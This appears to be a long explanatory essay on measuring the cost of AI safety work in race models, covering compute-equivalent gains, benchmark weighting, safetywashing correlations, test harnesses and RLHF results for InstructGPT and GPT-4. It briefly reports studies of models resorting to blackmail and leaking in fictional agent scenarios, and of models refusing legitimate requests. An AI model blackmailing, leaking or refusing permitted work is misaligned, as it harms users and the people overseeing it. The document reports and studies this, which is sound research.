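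A development tax is mostly a one-time cost. Leike guesses that InstructGPT cost roughly 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3. He thinks aligning a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken a similar effort, so the tax shrinks as a share of the total as models grow, at least while the same methods work. The time-to-deployment tax applies once to each model. Leike expects more capable models to need new methods because people will struggle to judge the models' work without AI help, so past time savings may not continue.

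Developers can often meet the same safety goal by spending compute either on training or on each request. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) compared ways of learning from human feedback. In its experiments, a standard reinforcement learning method took less than two hours on a machine with eight processors. Having the model write 16 answers and keep the best required no training but could take 16 times as much compute per request. A developer with few users might prefer the extra answers, while one with millions would probably train. The analyst has to fix the number of requests before putting both on one scale of x.

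A large percentage can mislead if the base is small. Leike imagines AI systems doing alignment research that would cost 1 percent as much as developing the next model. A tax of 1,000 percent on that research would raise its cost to only 11 percent of the cost of developing the model.

### Compute, labour, training examples and time

Ouyang and colleagues report how many prompts and how much compute went into InstructGPT, and Leike gives rough figures for its total cost and duration. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computation at a million billion operations per second.

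| Unit | Safety effort for InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| Training prompts | About 13,000 for instruction tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning |
| Compute | About 65 petaflop/s-days, or 1.8 percent of GPT-3's 3,640 |
| Total development cost | 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's |
| Serial time | About nine months |

The number of training examples is a good unit for an experiment that varies the dose of a single method, but a poor one for comparing methods. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) estimates the compute that different methods need for the same number of prompts. DPO processes twice as much text as instruction tuning because each prompt comes with a pair of answers. Methods that generate new answers during training need far more compute, because by the paper's formula, generating one answer takes about as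 much as processing 240 complete texts.

Measuring safety effort in compute suits race models that divide compute between safety and performance, but it omits human labor. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) discusses a system trained to check each step of a mathematical solution. The training used about 0.001 percent as much compute as the original model, but people had to label 800,000 steps. At five seconds a step, that would take more than 1,100 hours.

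Serial time is harder to buy than either compute or labour. A laboratory can hire more people to compare answers, but they cannot start until a model has written the answers, and the laboratory cannot train the reward model until they have made the comparisons. The discussion of *a note about differential technological development* makes a similar distinction between research that needs serial time and research that many people can do in parallel. In a race, nine months of waiting may matter more than 1.8 percent of the compute.

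### Effective serial speed

Redwood Research, which works on controlling possibly misaligned AI, uses a unit that can combine these costs, called effective serial speed. Its *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* defines this as the developer's rate of progress towards its goals, relative to its rate if it completely ignored "action risk", the risk that misaligned actions by its own AI cause a catastrophe. If a safeguard delays the developer as much as slowing all its compute and labour by 20 percent would, effective serial speed is 0.8 and a 12-month project takes 15 months.

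Losing 20 percent of research compute is usually less serious than a 20 percent slowdown. In Gan's model, a laboratory that loses 20 percent of its research compute still works at about 89 percent of its former speed. It would have to lose 36 percent to slow down by 20 percent.

To convert InstructGPT's nine months into an effective serial speed, an analyst has to know what else the developer could do in that time. Suppose each new model would otherwise take 27 months. If alignment stops all other work, each model takes 36 months and the speed is 0.75. If the developer can do six of the nine months alongside other work, each model takes 30 months and the speed is 0.9. Neither figure includes any benefit from a more useful model.

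Redwood Research's definition also implicitly uses a developer that ignores action risk as its baseline. Such a developer would still do safety work for as long as each added unit increased its progress, which on the curve 8x − x² means four units. Suppose a developer makes 100 points of progress a year without safety work, 116 with four units and 112 with six. Its effective serial speed at six units is then 112/116, or about 0.97. Comparing it with a developer that did no safety work would give 1.12 instead.

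### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues wanted to compare improvements that researchers had measured on different tests. They restate each one as a compute-equivalent gain, using four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model without the improvement.
2. Measure the performance of a model that had the same training compute and the improvement.
3. Estimate how much training compute a model without the improvement would need to match it.
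4. Divide that amount by the original training compute.

A gain of 5 means that the improvement raised the score as much as five times the training compute would have. An analyst can also use the measure for losses. If a model with a safeguard performs like an unprotected model trained on 80 percent of the compute, the gain is 0.8.

For InstructGPT, Davidson and colleagues start with people's ratings of its answers. Instruction tuning improved the ratings more than a 30-fold increase in model size, and RLHF then improved them more than a further 130-fold increase. Multiplying these factors gives a gain above 3,900. On three other tests the gain was above 130, and on many others there was no gain.

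The figure of 3,900 is measured against GPT-3 with a good prompt. The prompt alone had improved the ratings more than a 130-fold increase in model size did, so multiplying the gains in the same way would give a gain above 500,000 over GPT-3 without a prompt. Measured against the instruction-tuned model, the gain is only known to exceed 130. The larger figures deserve little trust. Nobody had trained a model with 3,900 times GPT-3's compute for comparison, and Davidson and colleagues suspect that combined improvements are worth less than the product of their separate gains. They also warn that the ratings are too favourable a test, since RLHF trains the model to do well on them.

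Despite these problems, the unit makes opportunity cost simple to include. If a safety measure takes a fraction f of the training compute, the developer could have trained a model with 1 + f times the compute instead. The measure pays for itself in capability only if its compute-equivalent gain exceeds 1 + f. For InstructGPT the threshold is about 1.018. (Davidson and colleagues put the compute cost lower, at about 0.3 percent, based on the amount of text used in training.)

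With β = 0.5 in Jensen and colleagues' performance equation, a gain of 130 multiplies performance by about 11, while using the 1.8 percent for more pretraining would have raised it by about 0.9 percent. On a test where InstructGPT brought no gain, the only effect of using the 1.8 percent for alignment is to forgo that 0.9 percent improvement. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones.

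A gain measured on one model may not hold for a larger one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that, when an innovation's value depends on scale, the growth of its compute-equivalent gain depends entirely on the reference model. Such an innovation may appear to bring unlimited progress relative to one older design and none relative to another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme theoretical case in which better algorithms eventually stop raising capability until the developer adds more training compute. The analyst should therefore report the size and type of the reference model with every gain. The method also fails where more training compute would not raise the score, because no amount of added compute would match the improvement.

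### Work that serves both product and safety

When a technique makes a model both safer and more useful, the analyst must decide how much of its cost and gain to attribute to safety. Suppose the first four units of effort on the curve went to RLHF, which served both purposes, and the last two went to safeguards that only improve safety.

| Part of the first four units counted | Safety effort | Change in capability | Average return | Slope now |
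|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | +12 | +2 | −4 |
| Half | 4 | +4 | +1 | −4 |
| None | 2 | −4 | −2 | −4 |

Counting the whole gain is justified if the gain is integral to the technique, as *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues about RLHF. The full count then describes the choice the developer actually had.

A share is more reasonable if the developer can identify the safety component. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests adding synthetic data, meant to improve alignment, to an existing pretraining mix. An analyst could count the cost of making and processing that data without counting all of pretraining. For RLHF, the share of comparisons that concern harmful requests might be a rough guide to cost. It would be a worse guide to the gain, because a few comparisons could greatly change the model's behavior.

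The argument for counting none of the first four units as safety effort is that race models exist to explain what developers neglect under competition, and competition does not lead them to cut those units. On this view, safety effort starts at the helpful-only model, and the response is −y², where y is the number of units beyond the fourth, so every unit counted reduces capability.

The right count depends on what the developer would have done without any concern for safety. If it would have trained the same helpful model anyway, the analyst should count only the additional cost of making the model safe and the change in capability that followed. If it would have released something less useful, the analyst should also include the early gain. The estimate for a current model should usually exclude long-term alignment research. Leike argues that finding a solution that works for AI of any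 capability would be a one-time cost, and that today's models don't need it.

The same question affects policies that set a minimum for safety work. Gan notes that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured to aligning superintelligent AI, and that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research. If work that improves the product counts towards such a minimum, a developer could meet it without giving up much. In Gan's simulations, committing to a fixed rule before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless that research also advances capability.

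An analyst should state which techniques count, what the developer would have done instead and what share of each technique the estimate includes. The same share should apply to cost and gain. Counting half the cost of the first four units but all 16 points of their gain would double their average return from 4 to 8. Reporting the result with dual-purpose work fully included and fully excluded shows readers whether the sign of the average depends on the accounting, as it does here. The slope at x = 6 is −4 in every row because the next unit has no product use. If that unit were dual-purpose, the analyst would have to decide how much of it to count before estimating the slope.

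## Choosing the benchmarks that stand for capability

Performance in a race model means whatever wins the race, so an analyst should decide what the developers are competing for before choosing a test. The speed of AI research is the natural measure for a race to build the AI first, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. If the developers are competing for a market, user preference or revenue may be a better measure.

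| Candidate | Race it suits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| User preference | Competition for consumers | Errors that users can't spot, and long pieces of work |
| Exam-style tests | None directly, but they are cheap and cover many subjects | Use of tools, persistence, and whether anyone wants the product |
| Long agentic tasks, in which a model acts through software over many steps | Competition to automate work | Everyday quality of answers |
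| Revenue | Competition for customers and investors | Capability that the developer keeps for its own use |
| Speed of AI research | A race to build a more powerful system first | The customers who pay for the research |

Exam scores are only a loose guide to a model's other capabilities. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) combined two exam-style tests, MMLU and GPQA, into one score and compared it with the success of 20 models on 40 multi-turn conversational retail tasks. The rank correlation was +0.60, where +1 means that both measures put the models in the same order, −1 means that the orders are opposite, and a value near 0 means that they are unrelated. Two models with equal exam scores can therefore differ considerably on such tasks.

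Revenue reflects much that the tests leave out, but it also reflects price, brand and distribution, and it arrives late. It depends too on what customers are allowed to do with a model. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced in September 2026, scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of cyber ability, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. But OpenAI restricts requests that could lead to advanced attacks, so customers can't buy all of that ability. OpenAI also presents Astra's better alignment as a reason to delegate more tasks to it. If customers agree, alignment work could raise revenue without changing test scores.

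The speed of AI research matters most for a race to AGI and is the hardest to observe from outside. Redwood Research's effective serial speed is one such measure, but developers hold most of the data needed to estimate it.

### How the choice of tests sets the sign

Suppose a safety measure adds 10 points on a preference test and removes 4 on a reasoning test. The numbers are invented, but researchers have found both regressions after RLHF and losses on reasoning tests after safety training. If preference has weight w and reasoning has the rest, the index changes by

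10w − 4(1 − w).

Suppose safety work raises a model's score on a preference test by 10 points and lowers its score on each reasoning test by 4. If the preference test has weight w and reasoning has the rest, the change in measured capability is 10w − 4(1 − w). This is positive only when w is above 4/14, or about 0.29. Equal weights give a gain of 3 points. A plain average of one preference test and four reasoning tests gives a loss of 1.2 points, because it sets w to 0.2 even if the analyst never chose a weight.

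The threshold also depends on how the scores are scaled. If models typically differ by 20 points on the preference test and by 4 on the reasoning test, the measure raises the preference score by half a typical difference and lowers the reasoning score by a full one. An analyst who standardises the scores would then need to give preference a weight above two thirds to report a gain.

The weights can come from the race model. If a one-point gain in preference raises the chance of winning by 0.3 percentage points and a one-point gain in reasoning raises it by 0.6, preference has a weight of one third. With these weights, the safety measure raises the chance of winning by 0.6 percentage points. If reasoning mattered three times as much as preference, the same measure would lower the chance of winning.

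The choice of tests can also change the whole curve. Suppose x units of safety effort change the preference score by 16x − x² and the reasoning score by −x². Averaging the two with equal weights gives the familiar 8x − x², but changing the weights changes the curve.

| Weight on preference | Index | Peak | Slope at x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −x² | x = 0 | −12 |
| 0.25 | 4x − x² | x = 2 | −8 |
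| 0.5 | 8x − x² | x = 4 | −4 |
| 0.75 | 12x − x² | x = 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 16x − x² | x = 8 | +4 |

Two analysts with identical data could disagree about whether the sixth unit of safety work helped if they weight the benchmarks differently. They should ask for the results on each benchmark before accepting any index, because they can reweight those results for a different race but can't recover them from an average.

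### Safety scores that track capability

The tests that stand for safety need the same care, because many of them largely measure capability. To find which ones, Ren, Basart and colleagues (*Safetywashing*, 2024) gave 26 chat models 12 capability tests covering knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled the scores on each test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most. This first component accounted for 70.8 percent of the variance, and a model's value on it became its capability score. The scores ran from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct to −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat.

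Ren and colleagues then scored the models on safety tests, reversed the scales where necessary so that higher meant safer, and computed the rank correlation with the capability score. They did the same with training compute for the 21 models that had an estimate. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. They called any correlation below 0.4 low.

| Safety test | What it covers | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
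|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising AI | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, for research on supervising AI | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous models | 0.62 | 0.62 |
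| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat refusals | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability and compute. A developer could raise such scores by training a larger model and present the result as safety progress, which they call safetywashing. They recommended that every new safety test be published with its correlation with capability, that designers look for tests that don't correlate with capability, and that developers claim safety progress only when safety improves relative to capability. They also argued that if a safety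 property improves as models grow, researchers may do more good by working on problems that stay the same or get worse.

The formula used to score calibration can determine whether it correlates strongly with capability. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. It had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU when measured by the Brier score, but 0.20 when measured by root mean squared calibration error. The Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error, and that term shrinks as a model becomes more accurate.

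In a race model, a safety score that tracks capability makes safety and capability look complementary by construction. An analyst who used TruthfulQA for s in Jensen and colleagues' model would see safety rise with performance and might conclude that theta was negative. WMDP scores for the same AI models would be evidence for a positive theta. Chatbot Arena could even be used to measure both alignment and performance, in which case the analyst would be correlating a score with itself.

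The bias can also be in the opposite direction. AgentHarm tests whether a model carries out harmful multi-step tasks. As Wang and colleagues point out, a failed attempt counts as safe, so an incompetent model can look safer than a competent one that attempts the same tasks.

### Objections and later evidence

A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability, because some kinds of safety may really improve with capability. Ren and colleagues accept this, and add that a low correlation doesn't prove a test is good. A stronger objection to relying on the correlation is that researchers can hold the model constant. Even the Brier score may isolate the effect of a calibration method applied to one model. Ren and colleagues reply that such norms have been weak in practice, and that popular tests attract people who ignore them. That is a good reason to design better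 tests, but an analyst who runs the experiment can still hold the model constant.

The capability score is the weighted sum of 12 test results that varied most across 26 models, all from 2024 or earlier and with 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters. That sum may not be what decides a race. None of the tests measured user preference, so the safety measure that added 10 points on preference and removed 4 on reasoning would count as a pure loss.

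*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the closest study to a replication, supports the main finding. It tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed results from 48 of the benchmarks. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same safety concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. The general pattern held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

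Desai and colleagues also found that the format of a test often mattered more than its subject. In a joint regression on whether two tests shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format, the coefficient for format (0.275) was twice that for concept (0.138). When they classified format only by whether a language model graded the test, its coefficient was 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared. Some of the link between safety and capability scores may therefore come from the way researchers pose and mark the questions. They did not remove the general ability factor from their comparisons, so their study can't fully separate the two explanations.

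For models that act as agents, the evidence is less stable. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) notes preliminary reports that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. Using 21 models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 between exam scores and the avoidance of blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios. With 40 models the correlation was −0.16, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether the relationship had really changed.

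Small samples can easily produce misleading correlations between benchmarks. Wang and colleagues initially compared seven models on two safety tests, one for recognising harmless behaviour and one for refusing harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off, but it was +0.02 with 18 models. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

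### A correlation as a parameter of a race model

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) incorporates the correlation from *Safetywashing* into a race model. Kapelko proposes that a regulator pair laboratories that could gain by sharing compute or data, charge them a fee equal to the extra expected damage from faster development (a Pigouvian tax), and spend the money on alignment research. The proposal aims to eliminate what Kapelko, following Tan, calls the Suicide Region, a range of conditions in which competition drives developers to deploy a system even though the expected payoff, counting the risk of disaster, is negative.

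Some of the money leaks into capability. If F is the fund's income per unit of time, the rate of safety learning, λ, grows by α(1 − ρ)F per unit of time, while the growth rate of the developers' value, which stands for capability progress, is

μ = μ₀ + κρF.

α measures how well money buys safety, and κ measures how strongly leaked money speeds up capability. The parameter ρ runs from 0, where all the money serves safety, to 1, where it all serves capability. Kapelko defines ρ as the correlation between the funded work and the first principal component from Ren and colleagues.

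The fund has to produce enough safety before the leading developer reaches the point of deployment. In the simpler version of the model, this is possible only if ρ is below

ρ_crit = τΓα / (τΓα + L*κ),

where τ is the time spent on safety research before deployment, Γ is the leader's distance from the deployment threshold on a logarithmic scale, and L* is the amount of safety learning required. Suppose τΓα = 3 and L*κ = 2, so that ρ_crit = 0.6. Compared with a fund that has no leakage, the regulator needs twice the income at ρ = 0.3 and six times at ρ = 0.5. At 0.6 or above, no amount is enough. In Kapelko's stricter version, which adds up safety learning over time, a very large fund fails at any ρ above zero because the leak eventually outpaces the gain in safety.

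The structure is useful because it shows that more safety funding can backfire if enough of it speeds up capability. But Ren and colleagues' correlations do not measure ρ, the share of a fund that ends up as capability progress. They describe how models rank on a benchmark, so a correlation of 0.8 does not mean that 80 percent of the money becomes capability progress. Rank correlations also do not reflect the size of an effect, so a project that barely improves capability could have the same correlation as one that improves it greatly. Several of the measured correlations are negative, which a share cannot be.

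Kapelko suggests taking κ from *Safetywashing* as well, using the average capability gain per dollar of interpretability research, the study of models' inner workings. Ren and colleagues do not report this figure, and they say their study does not cover transparency, which includes interpretability.

A correlation across models cannot be used to estimate the causal effect of safety effort. Suppose larger developers do more safety work, each unit of effort lowers capability by 4 points, and the safety score equals final capability plus 5 points per unit of effort.

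| Developer | Capability without safety work | Safety effort | Capability with safety work | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 24 | 1 | 20 | 25 |
| Medium | 58 | 2 | 50 | 60 |
| Large | 92 | 3 | 80 | 95 |

Capability, safety effort and the safety score rise together across developers, and every rank correlation is +1. But one more unit of effort would make any of these developers 4 points less capable. The correlations are positive because large developers have more of all three. Wang and colleagues found a hint of the same problem in real data. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety varied in sign, averaging −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaking and +0.26 for resisting jailbreaks. They caution that none of their results is causal.

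To estimate the effect of effort, a researcher has to vary the effort on one model and measure what changes. The correlation is still useful earlier, for deciding which safety tests to trust.

Kapelko proposes that the regulator fund only projects whose measured ρ is below a limit, and argues that even a poor measurement would at worst reproduce today's allocation, in which funders don't measure leakage at all. That seems too optimistic. A filter based on the wrong quantity could reject work that makes models safer because more capable models also score higher on its benchmark. Even an accurate average for the whole fund wouldn't be enough to judge the next grant, which might leak far more or less than the earlier ones.

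### Saturated tests, faulty tests and test software

When models have nearly mastered a test, it is saturated, and gains or losses in capability barely change their scores. If a safeguard cut the odds of a correct answer by a third, a model that scores 50 percent would fall to 40. One that scores 97.6 percent, as Astra did on the difficult mathematics problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, would fall only to 96.4, and one at 99.9 percent would lose about a twentieth of a point. Desai and colleagues excluded four benchmarks because the best model barely beat the median one. Astra scored 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests software work, so a loss would still be visible there. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8, so a safeguard that lowered Astra's score by just over 2 points would have erased its lead.

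Faulty questions shrink differences too. If a fifth of the questions have wrong answer keys and every model fails them, a true loss of 5 points appears as 4. A faulty scoring rule can even reverse a ranking. In R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Wang and colleagues showed that always answering "unsafe" scores 0.690, which beats five of the 21 models they tested. Safety training that only made a model answer "unsafe" more often could therefore raise its score.

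Automated benchmark scores can also change with a model's answer style even when its ability stays the same. Desai and colleagues compared their model rankings with those of HELM, an earlier large study. On four tests that required a free-form answer to match a label exactly, the average correlation was 0.25, against 0.74 on the other ten shared tests. They attribute the difference to formatting, since HELM's prompts included worked examples and theirs did not. Safety training that taught a model to add a warning before each answer could similarly make it appear less capable.

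The largest differences come from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember between steps. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness in September 2026. The Standard harness carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. It cost less too, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness.

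The gap of 37.2 points is more than twelve times a safety tax of 3 points. If an analyst tested the unprotected model with one harness and the protected model with the other, the difference between harnesses would obscure the safeguard's effect. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (The Next Web), reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. She also notes that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. The analyst should therefore record the test version along with the score.

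Public comparisons had already mixed the two harnesses. Many reports set Astra's 99.9 percent beside 7.8 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like improvement was 54.9 points, not the 92.1 implied by those reports. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that retained reasoning and condensed context greatly improved Sol's results too. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the improved score as 38.3 percent. That is nearly five times 7.8, but OpenAI's title claims a tripling, so the two scores probably come from different sets of tasks.

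François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considers general settings fair if every customer can use them and the developer reports the settings and the cost. An analyst measuring a safety tax should use the same harness with and without the safety measure, preferably the one that the developer's customers or researchers use. But if the safety measure itself changes the harness, for instance by forbidding hidden reasoning to pass from one step to the next, the analyst should count the resulting loss as part of the tax.

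## Measuring the first units: instruction tuning and human feedback

The best-documented measurements of how the first units of safety work affect capability date from 2022 and 2023. Developers have long since replaced the models studied, but the researchers had access to the raw models and could compare them with trained versions. People liked the trained models' answers much more, but the training improved scores on standard tests far less, and sometimes lowered them.

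### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps: instruction tuning, training a reward model and reinforcement learning. Contractors wrote about 13,000 example answers for the instruction tuning. They also ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on these rankings. The reinforcement learning included a penalty for drifting too far from the instruction-tuned model.

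They did this with models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. At every size, people preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, and they also preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3. A well-chosen prompt improved on raw GPT-3, instruction tuning improved on that, and reinforcement learning brought a further improvement. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, and the results barely changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

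The content of the training data mattered more than its quantity. The researchers also tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from the public datasets that Wei and colleagues had used. People preferred the full InstructGPT to this model 78 percent of the time, and they also slightly preferred the model that had imitated the contractors' 13,000 answers. The researchers attribute this to the content of the public datasets, largely classification and short questions, which made up only about 18 percent of customers' requests. So even within one method, the number of training examples can be a poor measure of effort.

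The two training stages also differed in how much compute they used. For the largest model, instruction tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60. Together they used less than 2 percent as much compute as pretraining. These figures don't include the contractors' work.

### What "more so than a 100x model size increase" measures

Ouyang and colleagues write that RLHF made models more helpful to users, "more so than a 100x model size increase". They base this on a comparison of the smallest InstructGPT with the largest GPT-3, which has about 135 times as many parameters. The comparison measures how often people preferred one model's answers to the other's on the kinds of request that OpenAI's customers were making at the time.

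The smallest InstructGPT still scored well below the largest GPT-3 on tests of ability. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, the small model scored 55.9 percent and the large one 79.1, both with worked examples in the prompt. On DROP, which tests reading combined with simple arithmetic, the scores were 23.9 and 35.3.

The comparison is also measured in parameters, and a model with 100 times the parameters normally needs more than 100 times the training compute. Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain for InstructGPT is also based on people's ratings, so it has the same limitation. An analyst could use the figure to model a race to win chatbot users in 2022, but it would be of little use for modeling a race to automate research.

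### Losses on public tests and how to reduce them

Reinforcement learning alone made the largest model worse on several public tests. The researchers then mixed in pretraining data, so the model kept learning to predict ordinary text while it learned from rewards. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with worked examples in the prompt. Higher is better on every test.

| Test | GPT-3 | Instruction tuning only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining data |
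|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuAD v2 (reading) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| RTE (whether a conclusion follows) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

Mixing in pretraining data removed most of the losses, and people liked the answers about as much as before, but reinforcement learning took twice as long. An analyst who records the smaller tax should also record this extra effort. The alternative, a stronger penalty for drifting, did not work. On the smallest model, a penalty 100 times the default still left losses on the reading tests and also lowered the reward.

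Some losses remained even with the pretraining data. Without worked examples in the prompt, the largest model's DROP score fell from 27.5 to 15.2. Instruction tuning alone had lowered it to 15.8, so nearly all of the loss on this test came from the cheapest step.

Another experiment comes close to tracing the worked curve. The researchers trained the smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, for twice as long as usual, with pretraining data mixed in, and tracked its scores on DROP and SQuAD. The model was better than GPT-3 on both tests early in the run and slightly worse by the end. Only the amount of training changed, so the later part must have had a negative marginal return on these tests. The evidence is thin because the model was small and the changes were small and measured on only two tests, but comparing only the start and end points would have missed the early rise.

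### Small models lose and large models gain

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied the same question at Anthropic, with models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They collected two sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, people asked the models for assistance and chose the better of two answers. For harmlessness, people tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful answer. The researchers used both sets in RLHF.

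The researchers averaged accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and language. Small models scored much lower after RLHF. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher without worked examples in the prompt and about the same with them. They conclude that for large models, the answer to whether alignment training compromises capability is "an almost-categorical no".

Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the difference between small and large models. People had compared answers written mostly by 52-billion-parameter models, so their feedback may have suited large models better. The multiple-choice format also tended to help large models and hurt small ones. Still, the pattern matches what Askell and colleagues found with a safety prompt, and it suggests that analysts should not apply an estimate from a small model to a large one.

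The researchers also applied RLHF to models already trained on Python code. The feedback contained almost no programming, yet the large models improved on HumanEval, a test in which a model completes a function from its description. To check that sampling settings didn't explain the gain, the researchers tried ten combinations for each of the largest models and compared the best results, and the RLHF models still scored higher. But when given a prompt with a couple of code examples, the original code model did slightly better than it did with RLHF.

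### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4, a much stronger model, before and after RLHF. On multiple-choice questions from exams written for people, the raw model averaged 73.7 percent and the RLHF version averaged 74.0 percent. Scores rose on some exams and fell on others. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam performance came mainly from pretraining.

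This comparison covers more safety work than the InstructGPT experiment did. During RLHF, OpenAI also rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones that it might have refused. Exam questions rarely call for a refusal, so the average exam score would barely reflect the harm to users whose legitimate requests the model refused. It also would not reflect much of the benefit of following instructions, because a raw model can answer multiple-choice questions without being good at conversation.

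Other measures changed more, including calibration. Before the further training, GPT-4 was well calibrated on a sample of MMLU questions, but afterwards the probabilities it gave its answers were much less reliable. This could matter to a company that uses those probabilities to decide which answers a person should check. Ren and colleagues class calibration as a safety property, so training meant partly to make the model safer also made it less safe in one respect.

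TruthfulQA went the other way. Raw GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at avoiding common misconceptions, and RLHF then improved it greatly. (OpenAI had not checked whether the RLHF data contained questions from the test.)

### A tax measured from the instruction-tuned model

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* uses a later baseline, a model that had already been instruction-tuned. The researchers tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, on people's conversations with ChatGPT. They then used Bai and colleagues' comparisons to train it further with a simple form of RLHF, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the model learns to imitate it. They repeated this cycle many times and tested the model along the way.

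Plotting test scores against reward gives a trade-off curve for each kind of test. As reward rose, scores for translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while scores for common sense rose at first and then fell. The instruction-tuned model was apparently already past its peak on translation and reading comprehension but could still improve a little on common sense.

The horizontal axis of these curves is reward, which is a result of training rather than a measure of effort. If later cycles raise the reward more slowly, a unit of reward takes more work late in the run than at the start. To turn the curves into C(x), an analyst would need to know the compute and labour used to reach each point.

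The tax also depended heavily on technique. The researchers compared several ways of limiting it, including stopping early and penalising changes to the model, and found that one of the simplest worked best. They averaged the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, from before and after RLHF:

averaged weights = (1 − α) × weights before RLHF + α × weights after RLHF.

Setting α to 0 gives the instruction-tuned model, and setting it to 1 gives the model after full RLHF. At values in between, the averaged models' test scores fell less for a given reward than those of nearly all the alternatives. Replaying pretraining data, which had helped InstructGPT, did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much replayed data as RLHF data. The researchers recommend an α of about 0.2.

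They then let α differ between the first, middle and last layers of the model. Averaging only the first layers raised both the reward and the test scores. They attribute this to low-level features, such as the representation of words, that both kinds of task use. On Zephyr-7B-β, a model that other developers had trained with DPO, the refined method raised the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to a reference model's from 8.1 to 9.3 percent, the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2.

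Averaging could avoid part of the measured tax, though the researchers say it did not eliminate it. A developer under competitive pressure would probably adopt a fix that takes so few resources, so the tax that remains after averaging is the better estimate for a race model.

### Placing the results on one curve

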